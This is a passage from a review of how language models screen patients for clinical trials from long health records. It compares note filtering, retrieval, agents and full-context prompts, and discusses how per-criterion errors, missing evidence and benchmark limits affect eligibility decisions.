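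Models improved much less at combining evidence from several visits. GPT-5.1 struggled with this on MedLoCoMo, and all nine models in BRIE did worse on such questions than on those about a single event. A related problem is choosing among near-identical entries with different dates, which larger context windows make worse by letting in more of those entries. A hospital that switches to a newer model can therefore expect it to miss fewer isolated facts, but should test separately whether it picks the right one of ten similar results.

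## Choosing which notes or passages to include

If similar entries mislead a model more than length does, one remedy is to leave most of the record out of the prompt. A researcher or a program then has to choose which text to include, and the model can't use facts from the passages left out. The simplest methods select notes by their labels, and more elaborate ones select notes or passages by their content.

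### Filtering by note type, date or specialty

A filter selects notes much as a doctor does with a thick chart. For a cancer trial, it might keep pathology, radiology, surgery and oncology notes and drop the rest. *The Daily Dose* (2026), which describes a tool for radiation oncologists, includes a trial-screening prompt of this kind. It instructs the model to fetch the pathology and radiology reports and the notes of named specialties such as surgery and urology. The model then builds a timeline of important events, lists possible trials and assesses them one by one.

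It can be hard to tell which notes are relevant. Sivaraman, Turnham and colleagues (2026), in *"I Know Where to Look," But Does the LLM?*, describe eight months of work with nine clinical researchers from seven cancer teams. They built Libretto, a program in which a researcher describes a fact and a language model extracts it from the notes. In many projects, much of the first selection of notes was irrelevant, which slowed the model and sometimes led to spurious outputs. One researcher wanted to keep oncology notes and found notes from hospital stays unhelpful. Agreeing on the right notes took hours of discussion because the clinicians didn't know how the database labelled them.

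A filter also can't indicate how far to trust a note, because it can only keep or drop text. One researcher took the date of diagnosis only from pathology specimens and never from a clinic note. Another found two conflicting results in a single pathology report and trusted the one in the diagnostics section over the one in the clinical history. Both researchers might still want the model to read the less reliable text for context.

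Labels and dates can also be unreliable. Çinar-Koraş, Bauer and colleagues (2026), in *Configurable Clinical Information Extraction with Agentic RAG*, examined about 1.2 million documents from 10,000 patients at a hospital in Essen, Germany. The hospital used over 1,000 document categories, many of which differed only in wording. The date in the database matched the date in the document's text for only 58.8 percent of documents, and the two were more than a day apart for 36.5 percent. True agreement is probably lower, because a document with no date in its text counted as a match. A filter for the past six months would therefore include some old letters and miss some recent results. The researchers first built a system that filtered by date, category and episode of care, then abandoned it.

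For the invented aspirin patient, a filter that selects only cardiology notes would keep the March 2022 letter. That letter is enough to tell whether she has ever taken aspirin to prevent a heart attack, but it is wrong about whether she takes it now.

### Keeping sentences that name a medical problem

Another method selects sentences instead of whole notes. Chen and colleagues trained a program to mark the medical problems, treatments and tests in the n2c2 records. They kept every sentence that contained a problem, such as "diabetes" or "chest pain", and joined them into one text. This cut the average input from 5,290 to 2,955 tokens.

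The method doesn't use the question, so it keeps the same sentences for all thirteen criteria. It may drop "Takes fish oil 1 g daily", "HbA1c 8.2" and "Seen with a Spanish interpreter" because they name no problem, although each could decide a criterion. It may also drop a date that is in its own sentence or at the head of the note.

### Retrieval by similarity, step by step

Retrieval chooses passages separately for each question. It usually works like this:

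1. A program cuts the notes into chunks. Myers and colleagues used overlapping chunks of 128 tokens, and Wornow and colleagues used chunks of up to 512.
2. A small language model, called an embedding model, turns each chunk into a vector, which is a list of several hundred numbers. Its training gives texts with similar meanings similar vectors.
3. The same model turns the eligibility criterion into a vector.
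4. The program scores each chunk by the angle between its vector and the criterion's.
5. It puts the highest-scoring chunks into the prompt with the criterion.

The score in the fourth step is the cosine similarity, where q is the criterion's vector and c is the chunk's:

similarity = (q · c) / (|q| × |c|)

If each vector had only two numbers, a criterion at (3, 4) would have a cosine similarity of 1 with a chunk at (6, 8), because the two vectors point in the same direction. Its similarity with a chunk at (4, −3) would be 0, because those vectors are at right angles.

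Embedding models tend to favour very short fragments, and clinical documents contain many of these because of their tables and forms. Çinar-Koraş and colleagues therefore reduced the similarity score of any chunk under 40 characters, halving it for a ten-character fragment.

### Problem sentences and retrieved passages on n2c2

Chen and colleagues compared both methods with the full text on the 86 n2c2 test patients. For retrieval, they used the ten closest passages, which averaged 1,403 tokens. The table gives micro-F1 for three models they trained on other n2c2 patients. The retrieval column gives results for the larger of two embedding models.

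| Model | Full text | Problem sentences | Retrieved passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters) | 0.8671 | 0.8293 | 0.8540 |
| GPT-OSS (20 billion) | 0.7910 | 0.7453 | 0.8117 |
| MedGemma (27 billion) | 0.8849 | 0.8629 | 0.8905 |

Keeping only problem sentences lowered the score of every model. For Llama 3.1, the loss corresponds to about 42 of the 1,118 decisions.

MedGemma with retrieval had the best score overall, but its lead over the full text was only 0.0056, or about six decisions, which is small on 86 patients. Retrieval lowered Llama's score by more than that. The comparison also slightly favours retrieval, because the "full text" was cut off at 8,192 tokens and the longest record had 15,186. The stronger result is that MedGemma did about as well with roughly a quarter of the text.

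The scores for single criteria vary much more. These appear to be MedGemma's, since the overall figures match.

| Criterion | Full text | Problem sentences | Retrieved passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speaks English | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.98 |
| Aspirin to prevent a heart attack | 0.77 | 0.58 | 0.77 |
| Creatinine above normal | 0.85 | 0.76 | 0.80 |
| Advanced coronary artery disease | 0.79 | 0.81 | 0.82 |
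| Drug abuse | 0.82 | 0.87 | 0.93 |
| Drinks over the recommended limit | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.90 |
| Makes own medical decisions | 0.69 | 0.63 | 0.59 |

Problem sentences did worst on criteria decided by a sentence that names a language, a drug or a test. They did slightly better than the full text on heart disease and drug abuse. Retrieval did much better than the full text on alcohol and drug abuse, perhaps because a record has only one or two lines about them, but so few patients in the dataset meet either criterion that a handful could account for these gains. Retrieval's largest loss was on recent heart attacks, where its passages may have lacked dates.

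Chen and colleagues also report that retrieval improved micro-F1 by 16.65 points. That figure is weak evidence of retrieval's effect because it compares MedGemma using retrieval with BERT, a far weaker model that read 512 tokens of problem sentences.

### Retrieval for trial screening in two other studies

Wornow and colleagues earlier tried retrieval with GPT-4 on the same patients, giving it the 1, 3, 5 or 10 closest chunks. Scores rose with the number of chunks but soon levelled off. With merged notes, GPT-4 beat the macro-F1 of the best system from the 2018 competition. It used about a third of the tokens when it answered one criterion at a time, and about half when it answered all criteria together. Without the full notes, it could not match that system's micro-F1 of 0.91, a gap they describe as unresolved.

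Two features of the pipeline may have limited the benefit of retrieval. When GPT-4 assessed all the criteria at once, the program joined the thirteen definitions into a single search query, so one vector had to represent unrelated criteria such as aspirin use, bowel surgery and speaking English. When each chunk went into its own prompt, retrieval could also increase the number of prompts. A patient with four notes needs four prompts without retrieval, but ten if the program retrieves the ten closest chunks.

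Li, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Lightweight Retrieval-Augmented Generation and Large Language Model-Based Modeling*, aimed for a system that a hospital could run cheaply on its own computers. Their program picks the four chunks closest to the trial's criteria and passes them to a model of 7 or 8 billion parameters. It then compresses the numbers that the model computes internally for the text and feeds them to a small classifier trained on patients with known labels, rather than having the model write an answer.

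They conclude that retrieval beats simpler methods, but their experiments can't show this because they all used the same retrieval step and never tested the full record. They did vary the training data, which came from five Mayo Clinic trials, all concerned with dementia or its prevention. When they left one trial's patients out of training, performance on that trial fell sharply, and it recovered as they put those patients back. A new trial has no labelled patients to train on, so this drop is a serious limit for screening.

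Their published formula also ranks chunks by total similarity to all of a trial's criteria. If a trial has ten criteria, a general summary with a similarity of 0.5 to each scores 5.0. An operation report with 0.9 for the surgery criterion and 0.4 for the other nine scores only 4.5, so it can be left out in favor of the summary, although it may be the only passage showing that the patient is ineligible. Searching separately for each criterion avoids this problem.

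### Retrieval and the newest notes in real hospital stays

The n2c2 records are so short that a model can read them whole. Myers and colleagues tested retrieval where the choice matters more, on real hospital stays that averaged 74,000 to 108,000 tokens. They set three tasks, with 200 stays each:

- List the scans and X-rays done during the stay, with their dates. The reference was the hospital's table of procedures.
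- List the antibiotics given for the main infection, with start and end dates. The reference was the list an infectious-disease specialist had written after reviewing the chart.
- List the diagnoses that mattered most during the stay. The reference was the billing codes, which another model had filtered using the discharge summary.

The models received either retrieved chunks or the newest notes up to a limit. Sixty chunks come to about 8,000 tokens, so the first two columns of figures compare similar amounts of text. For antibiotics, the score is the Jaccard index, which is the number of days in both the model's date range and the true one divided by the number of days in either. If a model answers 18 to 22 January and the truth is 16 to 20 January, the ranges share three days and together cover seven, so the score is 43 out of 100. The other tasks use F1, also out of 100, and a scan date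 that is one day off counts as correct.

| Task and model | 60 retrieved chunks | Newest 8,000 tokens | Newest 64,000 | Newest 128,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scans, GPT-4o-mini | 64.0 | 18.5 | 58.0 | 66.4 |
| Scans, o4-mini | 73.5 | 22.2 | 68.2 | 77.0 |
| Scans, DeepSeek-R1 | 75.3 | 23.3 | 68.9 | 77.1 |
| Antibiotics, GPT-4o-mini | 51.8 | 42.8 | 53.9 | 50.7 |
| Antibiotics, o4-mini | 58.6 | 55.3 | 66.0 | 61.1 |
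| Antibiotics, DeepSeek-R1 | 61.1 | 55.5 | 61.8 | 62.3 |
| Diagnoses, GPT-4o-mini | 38.1 | 38.6 | 39.5 | 39.2 |
| Diagnoses, o4-mini | 39.8 | 41.4 | 41.9 | 41.3 |
| Diagnoses, DeepSeek-R1 | 39.8 | 41.8 | 38.3 | 38.5 |

Retrieval helped greatly with scans. Scans happen throughout a stay, so the newest 8,000 tokens contain few of them, and the search query included "CT", a term that nearly all CT reports contain. With sixty retrieved chunks, the models came within 2 to 4 points of their scores with 128,000 tokens.

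For antibiotics, retrieval scored 3 to 9 points higher than the same amount of recent text. Two of the three models did slightly worse with 128,000 tokens than with 64,000, and the third gained half a point. When the models only had to identify which antibiotics the patient had received, without dates, all three did better with sixty retrieved chunks than with 128,000 tokens.

Retrieval did not help with diagnoses. Doctors repeat the main diagnoses in note after note, so the newest notes already contain them, and a query such as "What are the patient's diagnoses?" does not resemble any particular passage. The scores were also low and barely changed with the text the models received, which suggests that the task or the grading limited them.

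### When the search misses the evidence

Embedding models can match different words with the same meaning, so a search for "aspirin" can find "ASA". They do less well when the note contains only indirect signs of the answer. For example, many cancer trials require a certain performance status, a rating of how well the patient manages daily life. One clinician who worked with Sivaraman and colleagues said this rating is often missing from the notes, and teaches students to check whether the patient uses a walking aid or lives in a nursing home. A search for "performance status" may rank such details low, even though a strong model could interpret them if it received them.

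*EHR-MCP* (2025) warns that embedding models often fail to preserve the size of a number or its unit. A search for "HbA1c between 6.5 and 9.5 percent" therefore finds lines about HbA1c whether or not the value is in that range, and does not sort them by date. It is better to take laboratory values from the tables by test name and date.

Retrieving more passages reduces omissions but doesn't eliminate them. When Myers and colleagues retrieved only twenty chunks, they missed useful information for 32 percent of the antibiotics. Duplicated text makes omissions more likely, because copies of one sentence can take up most of the retrieval slots unless a program removes them first.

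### Proof of absence

Exclusion criteria often require a reader to establish that something never happened, for example that a patient has never had bowel surgery. Retrieval is poorly suited to this because it always returns the closest passages, even if none is relevant.

| What the prompt contains | What it supports |
|---|---|
| A note stating "no previous abdominal surgery" | No surgery up to the date of that statement, if it is accurate |
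| The whole record, with no mention of surgery | Probably no surgery, if the record is complete |
| Ten retrieved passages, with no mention of surgery | Unknown |

*When Absence Is Evidence* (2026) states the general rule that a missing entry justifies the answer "no" only if the text is complete and covers the whole question. Its tests include cases where the same fact is missing from both a complete source and an incomplete one, so a model that always answers "no" or always answers "unknown" will get some of them wrong.

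Models sometimes treat missing information as a negative finding. Sivaraman and colleagues used a program that split notes into chunks, and the model sometimes reported a negative result for a chunk that contained nothing on the subject. For the question of whether a patient had received further treatment after surgery, they solved this by telling the model to return nothing when a chunk had no evidence. *Can JEV Support Clinical Trial Criteria Assessment?* (2026) describes a note that recorded a current neurological examination but not whether the patient had had visual symptoms before admission. A Qwen model answered "no", while JEV, the system under test, left the answer uncertain.

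Even a prompt that includes all of a patient's notes may not show whether something is absent, because the notes can be incomplete. Myers and colleagues found that for 22.4 percent of the antibiotics they checked, the full notes lacked the information needed to identify the drug and its exact dates, usually because the patient had come from another hospital. In the five trials that Li and colleagues studied, database queries and word searches found no cognitive or genetic test results for any patient, although the trials required them, so the right response to such criteria is to order the test.

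### Agents that search the record in several steps

An agent is a language model that can call programs, read what they return and decide what to do next. It can therefore correct a poor first search, which single-step retrieval can't do. Moll, Lübberstedt and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic clinical reasoning over longitudinal myeloma records*, built one for patients with multiple myeloma, a blood cancer, at a hospital in Munich. It uses gpt-oss-120b and works in four stages:

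1. The model lists the information that the question requires and picks suitable instructions from a library of 41 modules. One module, for example, explains how to reconstruct a course of treatment.
2. It writes a search plan in which each step has a purpose and a condition for stopping.
3. It carries out the plan in up to eight rounds, using a keyword search of the reports, a search of laboratory values, and calculators for standard medical scores. It keeps a list of what is still missing. If a search returns nothing, the program widens it by asking for more results, shortening the query and finally dropping the date limits.
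4. It writes the answer with citations. Fixed rules favour later documents and put a treatment the patient received above one a doctor only planned.

Oncologists determined the correct answers to 469 questions about 100 patients. The questions ranged from looking up one medicine to judging whether a patient qualified for CAR-T, a therapy that uses modified immune cells. The researchers also tested the system, unchanged, on 89 questions about American patients in MIMIC-IV. All four methods used the same model, and the figures are percent agreement with the oncologists.

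| Method | All 469 questions | Hardest 90 questions | MIMIC-IV |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single search | 71.5 | 48.9 | 79.2 |
| Repeated search with reworded queries | 75.4 | 55.4 | 77.9 |
| Full context, newest first | 75.8 | 55.7 | 74.1 |
| Agent | 79.6 | 65.1 | 84.9 |

The agent's lead was largest on the hardest questions and the longest records, although the longest group had only ten patients. However, the instruction library, rather than the searching, may have produced the lead. Without the library, the agent scored 76.6 percent, less than a point above full context. Removing the type and date filters, the planning step or the calculators lowered the score by at most 0.4 points in each case. The other methods did not receive the library's instructions on how to reason about myeloma. Testing a full-context prompt with the same instructions would show how much the searching adds.

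The agent's errors were also more often clinically significant than the oncologists' disagreements with each other. In one run, the agent was wrong on 12.2 percent of questions, and 33 of its 57 errors were clinically significant. The oncologists had disagreed on 13.6 percent of questions, and 12 of their 64 disagreements were clinically significant. A separate review of 96 answers found 18 with no support in the documents they cited. For 15 of these, the search had missed the relevant document.

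Çinar-Koraş and colleagues replaced their failed filters with an agent. It can search the whole record by similarity, preview a short extract of each document's most relevant passages, open a document in full, and query the tables. It filled in 74 fields of a lymphoma registry for 99 patients, and physicians accepted 96.5 percent of the 7,326 results. The researchers did not compare the agent with a simpler method, so its design may have contributed little to this result.

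The registry study provides a rare measure of how often an empty answer is correct. The agent returned nothing 2,886 times, and physicians agreed 96.8 percent of the time that there was nothing to find. For dates, they agreed only 69.8 percent of the time, which matters for screening because many trial criteria depend on dates. Physicians accepted the treatment histories the agent assembled for only 59 of the 99 patients.

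Agents don't always beat simpler methods: on BRIE, the two Claude models did better with the newest notes than with their own searches.

### When the chosen passages disagree

Choosing the right passages does not show which of them are reliable. In Libretto, the model processed each chunk separately and treated whatever it extracted as true of the patient's whole history. One team's first attempt to extract tumour details produced more than 300 results for a single patient, most of them redundant.

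Sivaraman and colleagues found no way within the program to resolve contradictory extractions about whether a cancer had come back. A biopsy, a scan or a clinician's remark can be the first sign of a recurrence, and a scan may only raise a suspicion that a later biopsy confirms or rules out. A model that reads these one at a time can't compare them. The clinicians resolved the conflicts by considering the type of note, its date and whether it came from their own hospital, and they expected to keep doing so by hand.

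Only two of the fourteen extraction tasks worked without significant revision. The study is qualitative and gives no error rates, so it can't show how often irrelevant notes or conflicts led to a wrong result. The researchers did not see the model invent any facts, which suggests that the main difficulty was choosing and combining evidence.

### Passages or the whole record

The clearest reason to choose passages is cost. At $8 per million tokens, sending the average Stanford record to a model costs $3.73, while sending sixty chunks costs about six cents. Hospitals that run small models on their own computers benefit most, because those models have shorter windows and handle irrelevant text less well. In the tests by Akinrele and colleagues, small models gave better answers with retrieved passages than with the newest notes. A coordinator can also check ten passages in a few minutes, but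 not 400 notes.

The main argument for including the whole record is that a stronger model can't make up for a bad selection. If the search misses the operation report, every model will miss the operation, but if a model overlooks the report in a full record, a later model may find it. *ClinTraceBench* (2026), which uses dialogues made from patient records, supports this view. Retrieving ten passages instead of three raised the share of searches that found the needed evidence from 0.852 to 0.979. Accuracy did not rise consistently, perhaps because the model also needed the text around those passages, and full context remained more accurate.

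Better models also seem to need selection less. Moll and colleagues tried their agent with five models, and its advantage shrank for the two that did best without it. On BRIE, only the weakest model gained much from retrieval. Privacy rules kept Moll and colleagues from testing commercial models.

A screening program could also use the two approaches in sequence, searching first, setting aside patients with a clear exclusion, and then reading the full records of the rest. One passage can show that a patient has an excluding condition, but concluding that the patient has none requires the whole record. None of these studies tested this arrangement, and it could wrongly exclude a patient if the search finds an old suspicion but misses the later scan that ruled it out.

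## From a wrong fact to a wrong eligibility decision

The errors described so far each concern one fact, such as an operation the search missed or a drug the patient has stopped taking, but trial staff need a single answer about the whole patient. An eligible patient must meet every inclusion criterion and none of the exclusion criteria, so one wrong fact can reverse the decision even if the model gets everything else right. Some trials apply this rule separately to several cohorts, each with its own criteria. *SatIR* (2026) therefore uses a language model to first pick the cohorts relevant to a patient and then judge eligibility for each one.

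### How errors add up across criteria

If a model judges each criterion correctly with probability p, and its errors are independent, the chance that it judges all n criteria correctly is pⁿ. *Accountable AI with Grounded, Faithful, Consistent, Actionable Rationales* (2026), which presents a screening system called VERDICT, reports a median of 9 criteria per trial and a maximum of 65 across 263 trials from TREC 2021, a public test set for matching patients to trials.

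| Accuracy per criterion | All 9 correct | All 65 correct |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 63% | 3.6% |
| 98% | 83% | 27% |
| 99% | 91% | 52% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 94% |

The counts of criteria understate the work, because one criterion in a trial's published list can contain several conditions. VERDICT's developers split 348 criteria into their smallest parts and got 1,092 conditions, about three per criterion.

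A wrong answer on one criterion does not always change the decision. Take a trial with 9 criteria and a model that is right 95 percent of the time on each. An eligible patient passes only if the model gets all nine right, so the model loses 37 percent of eligible patients. A patient who fails exactly one criterion gets through only if the model misjudges that criterion and gets the other eight right:

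0.05 × 0.95⁸ ≈ 3.3 percent

With independent errors, then, the strict rule mostly turns away suitable patients and seldom admits unsuitable ones.

### Errors from one record come in groups

When the model answers every criterion from the same notes, one wrong fact can cause errors on several criteria. Suppose a hospital screens the invented aspirin patient in January 2024 for a trial of a new blood thinner. The table shows what happens if the June 2023 discharge summary is missing from the prompt.

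| Criterion | Correct answer | Likely answer without the discharge summary |
|---|---|---|
| Inclusion: heart attack in the past two years | Met (February 2022) | Met |
| Inclusion: takes aspirin daily | Not met | Met, from the medication list |
| Exclusion: bleeding ulcer in the past year | Present (June 2023) | No bleeding found |

The summary was the only note that recorded the bleeding and the order to stop aspirin. Without it, the model may rely on the medication list over the patient's own statement, and she then appears eligible for a drug that could make her bleed again. If the two errors were independent and each had a 5 percent chance, they would occur together in one patient in 400. But a single missing note can cause both, so the strict rule protects patients less than this calculation suggests.

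Grouped errors also make average accuracy misleading. Suppose a model is right on 97.8 percent of criteria for nine patients in ten, and on only 70 percent for the tenth, whose record is long and partly cut off. Its average accuracy is 95 percent. It judges all nine criteria correctly for 74 percent of patients overall, compared with 63 percent if errors were independent. Among patients with difficult records, however, it does so for only 4 percent. Asking the same model again would help little, since it would read the same incomplete text.

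Errors can also repeat across patients, because a program that misreads a criterion applies the mistake to everyone it screens for that trial. VERDICT converts each criterion into a logical formula, and an audit found that it had dropped part of a numerical range in at least four of 40 trials. For example, it had turned "aged 18 to 65" into "at least 18", so a 70-year-old would meet the criterion. Staff can catch this kind of error by checking the converted criteria once, before screening starts.

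### What each error does to the patient

The same mistake has opposite effects depending on whether the fact belongs to an inclusion or an exclusion criterion.

| Error | Inclusion criterion | Exclusion criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Truncation or a failed search removes a diagnosis | A suitable patient is lost | An unsuitable patient passes |
| The list still shows a medicine the patient has stopped | A patient who no longer takes a required drug passes | A patient who no longer takes a forbidden drug is lost |
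| A newly started medicine is missing | A patient on the required drug is lost | A patient on a forbidden drug passes |
| The model treats a ruled-out suspicion as a diagnosis | A patient without the disease passes | A patient is lost because of a disease they never had |
| A copied passage makes an old event look recent | A patient whose event was too long ago passes | A patient whose event was long enough ago is lost |

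Wrongly passing a patient can be dangerous if nobody notices before treatment starts. More often, the formal screening visit catches the error. *TrialTriage, a Semiautonomous Prescreening Workflow for Resolving Ambiguity* reports that each patient who fails screening costs $25,000 and takes up to 8.5 hours of staff time. It also cites a failure rate of 24.6 percent in early-stage trials, which reached 78.2 percent at a centre that also counted patients wrongly selected at the earlier, records-only stage.

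Wrong rejections are harder to notice because staff rarely recheck patients the program has ruled out. For a patient with advanced cancer, the missed trial may have been the only remaining treatment. VERDICT's developers point out that F1 and accuracy weight wrong acceptances and wrong rejections equally. They also expect wrong rejections to disproportionately affect people with sparse records, who may have changed doctors often or lack insurance. They did not test this, since their patient descriptions were invented.

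### Why "not met", "not documented" and "unknown" are different answers

When a model finds no proof that a patient meets a criterion, it could be in any of three situations, and staff need to respond differently to each.

| Answer | What the model found | What staff should do |
|---|---|---|
| Not met | Evidence that the condition does not hold | Reject the patient if it is an inclusion criterion, or continue if it is an exclusion criterion |
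| Not documented | Nothing on the subject in the notes it received | Check for missing notes, ask the patient or order a test |
| Unknown | Evidence that conflicts or lacks a needed detail, such as a date | Read the passages and settle the question |

If a program reduces all three to "no", missing information rules patients out on inclusion criteria and lets them through on exclusion criteria. The n2c2 labels mostly work this way. When a report had missing or contradictory information, *AI-Driven Patient Screening for Clinical Trials in Pancreatic Cancer* instead treated the inclusion criterion as met and the exclusion criterion as absent, so the patient remained a candidate. That is sensible for a first pass, but staff then can't tell from "eligible" alone which facts they still have to confirm.

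One of VERDICT's examples shows how much the convention matters. A 65-year-old man became short of breath after a hip replacement, and the trial was for people with a confirmed clot in the lung. His description contained no scan or blood test results. A prompt adapted from Wornow and colleagues' method marked the criteria that depended on those results "not met" and rejected him. VERDICT classified him as eligible, which matched the reference label, and listed 12 items to confirm at a visit. But the only inclusion criterion the description confirmed was his age, so "eligible" meant little more than that he was worth seeing at a visit. "Unknown" would have been more accurate for the trial's main requirement, a confirmed clot.

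Models can be poor at recognising when notes don't contain the answer to a question. *Can JEV Support Clinical Trial Criteria Assessment?* tested two models on 322 yes-or-no questions about MIMIC-III notes, with "insufficient information" as a third option and the correct answer to 142 of them. Qwen 3.8 Flash, a cheap model run with its reasoning switched off, chose that option for only 9.9 percent of the 142 and answered yes or no to the rest. JEV, which picks from fixed options instead of writing text, chose it for 56.3 percent. Switching on Qwen's reasoning raised its overall score by about three points, which could be due to chance. When the models answered questions in batches, their overall scores were nearly equal on the other two datasets, so JEV's large lead may be specific to these questions.

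Missing information was also the main reason VERDICT's decisions differed from the TREC 2021 labels. With GPT-5-mini, they differed on 59 of 363 patient-trial pairs. In 31 of those, VERDICT interpreted the criteria correctly but handled missing information differently from the people who made the labels. TREC has no stated rule for missing information, so some of these 31 may not be errors.

A model can make the wrong decision even when given an explicit rule. VERDICT's developers gave GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini verified facts for each criterion and applied the rule for missing information to each one in advance. The models reached the decision the rule required in only 71 to 81 percent of cases. A more reliable design has the model extract the facts and an ordinary program combine them. VERDICT does this with a logic solver, software that works out whether a set of conditions can all hold at once.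 CancerNetwork's *Closing the Trial Access Gap* describes another platform that combines language models with explicit logic. Researchers evaluated that platform over 12 months on 3,804 consecutive cancer patients.

### Benchmarks with one short description per patient

High scores on the common public benchmarks are weak evidence of how well a model handles joined notes. In TREC 2021, each patient has a single invented description, and the median description is 854 characters, or about 250 tokens. In the SIGIR 2016 set, which VERDICT's developers also used, the median is 440 characters. The average Stanford record that Cahoon and colleagues studied is about 1,800 times as long as a typical TREC description, and the average Stanford note is about four times as long.

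These descriptions contain no pasted passages and no later notes that contradict earlier ones, and they fit easily in any current context window. VERDICT's best F1 scores, 0.90 on the SIGIR set and 0.83 on TREC, therefore measure how well it interprets criteria and handles missing facts, but not whether it would pick the correct HbA1c result from three.

The benchmarks also measure something looser than eligibility. The TREC labels were made to test search engines, and 14 of VERDICT's 59 disagreements came from labels that reflected broad relevance instead of strict eligibility. The original SIGIR labels recorded whether a doctor would refer the patient, so VERDICT's developers replaced them with the majority vote of five GPT-5 prompts.

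Of the 31 studies that Morrison and colleagues reviewed, 16 share this limitation because they used only synthetic data. *Matching Patients to Clinical Trials with Large Language Models* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2024) introduced TrialGPT, one of the best-known systems, and tested it on 183 synthetic patients.

### TrialGPT on real progress notes

Syed, Hamidi and colleagues (2026), in *Translating evidence into practice*, adapted TrialGPT to screen real patients at a university health centre in San Antonio for a trial on psychosis related to Alzheimer's disease. The original system uses one patient's summary to look for suitable trials, but the hospital needed to look for suitable patients for one trial.

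The study used only the progress notes from 308 visits by 149 patients, about two per patient. Each note was converted to plain text and linked to its patient and visit. Mistral 7B, running on the hospital's own computers, read each note separately and in full. The system scored each visit, combined the scores for each patient, and counted a total of 2 or more as a match. A strong match scores close to 3.

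Two of three reviewers judged each patient against the trial protocol, and the principal investigator, who had treated all 149 patients, settled disagreements. Eleven patients were eligible. The system found nine and wrongly flagged three others, which gives a sensitivity (the share of eligible patients found) of 81.8 percent and a precision of 75 percent. Because so few patients were eligible, the 95 percent confidence interval for sensitivity is wide, from 52 to 95 percent. Overall accuracy was 96.7 percent, but a program that rejected every patient would have scored 92.6 percent.

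The researchers also compared the system with a trial screener who manually screened the 55 patients with scores between 1 and 3. This group included all 11 eligible patients.

| Method | Eligible patients found (of 11) | Ineligible patients flagged (of 44) |
|---|---|---|
| Adapted TrialGPT | 9 | 3 |
| Human screener | 4 | 1 |

Syed and colleagues suggest that human reviewers tend to exclude borderline patients when they are short of time and unsure. The comparison is small and involves one trial, but it is a reason not to assume that ordinary manual screening is correct.

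The system's five errors had identifiable causes:

- Two eligible patients scored about 1.7, just below the cut-off.
- Two patients had Lewy body disease, another form of dementia, and the system mistook their condition for psychosis related to Alzheimer's disease.
- One patient had recently had a worsening of heart disease, which the protocol listed as a safety exclusion.

Wrong inclusions like the heart patient's matter most. Syed and colleagues blame inconsistently worded criteria. The scoring may also have contributed, because good matches on several criteria can outweigh one exclusion in a total score, which the strict rule would never allow. They did not test the scoring's effect.

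The system never joined notes, so its results can't show how much joining them would help or harm. Syed and colleagues acknowledge that it does not capture how events at different visits relate in time, so it would be poorly suited to a criterion such as "stable dose for three months".

### Other studies with real patients

*Towards AI-Assisted Clinical Trial Matching* (Fang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested a newer version, TrialGPT 2.0, on 288 real cases from five settings. The text per patient was again short, averaging 22 words for telephone enquiries to a research hospital and 987 for cancer consultations. The system ranked trials by whether a clinician would recommend them, which differs from eligibility because a patient may qualify for a trial that offers little benefit. Its top ten included at least one clinician-recommended trial in about 91 percent of cases, and it cut clinicians'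 screening time by 55 percent.

They then used it for six months alongside a hospital's tumour board, a meeting where specialists discuss cancer patients. Staff and the system searched for trials separately, and the board chose from both lists. Trials that only the system had found made up 69 percent of the final recommendations. The number of cases with at least one recommendation rose by 90.9 percent, which implies an increase from 11 to 21 of the 27 cases. This is strong evidence that staff overlook trials, but this comparison did not test whether the system can find facts in a long record.

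Other real-world results are less favourable. In *Evaluating the potential of ChatGPT for patient identification*, which covered breast cancer trials, ChatGPT-4.0 wrongly marked six patients as eligible for one trial, while each of the four medical professionals wrongly marked at most one. For another trial, both the model and the professionals overlooked several suitable patients. In the survey reported in *The Daily Dose*, some staff complained that the tool often suggested trials the patient did not qualify for and that its summaries sometimes missed critical information. They wanted it to have better access to records from other hospitals.

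Weng, Yalamaddi and colleagues (2026), in *Assessment of Zero-Shot Large Language Model (LLM) Assisted Clinical Trial Matching Processes*, read a model's explanations for the trials on which it and human reviewers disagreed about one patient with pancreatic cancer. They judged that better prompting and better access to information could have prevented about 73 percent of the errors. They based this estimate on the explanations rather than on a second run of the model, and one patient can't show how common each cause is.

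### A quoted and dated source for each answer

Staff can check an answer quickly if the model supplies the evidence with it. For the invented aspirin patient, an entry might look like this:

```
Exclusion: bleeding ulcer in the past year
  Answer:      present
  Quote:       "Bleeding stomach ulcer."
  Source:      discharge summary, June 2023
  Screened on: January 2024 (7 months later)
  Notes read:  4 of 4
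```

A simple program can check that the quote appears in the named note and that the date falls within the window. It can also search earlier notes for the same sentence, to find out whether a doctor pasted it. The last line matters most when the answer is "not documented", because that answer has no quote to support it. If the model read only 2 of 4 notes, staff know that the missing evidence may be in the other two.

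A correct quote does not prove that the model found all the evidence, or that its stated reason determined its decision. The VERDICT paper tested the stated reasons. When a model rejected a patient, a second model edited the description to remove the reasons given, and the first model was asked again. VERDICT's own method changed its answer to "eligible" in 84 percent of cases, compared with 65 percent for the most consistent of the ordinary language-model methods and 27 percent for the prompt adapted from Wornow and colleagues. A clinician judged about a fifth of a sample of the edits invalid, so the exact rates are uncertain, but the gaps are large. Staff who resolve the problem a model names may find that it still rejects the patient.

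### A second pass on conflicts

VERDICT also checks whether the facts it has extracted are consistent with one another. For example, a patient can't have heart failure now and also have no history of it. When the program finds a clash, a language model rereads the description alongside the conflicting facts and makes the smallest correction that the text supports. If the text supports no correction, the original result stands. The program found clashes in about 27 percent of patient-trial pairs on the SIGIR set, even though the descriptions were short.

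A second pass would catch the conflicting January entries in the aspirin patient's joined notes, but not the missing discharge summary, because a fact that isn't in the prompt can't conflict with the other notes. VERDICT's descriptions had few contradictions like those in hospital records, so its results can't show how often a second pass would resolve such a contradiction correctly.

### Review by staff

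As a safeguard, staff usually check every patient the program proposes. This catches wrong inclusions but not wrong rejections, so the cut-off for review should be lower than the cut-off for a match. At 20 minutes per patient, reading all 149 San Antonio records would take about 50 hours. Checking only the 12 patients the system matched would take 4 hours but miss two of the 11 eligible people. Checking all 55 who scored at least 1 would take about 18 hours and include all 11.

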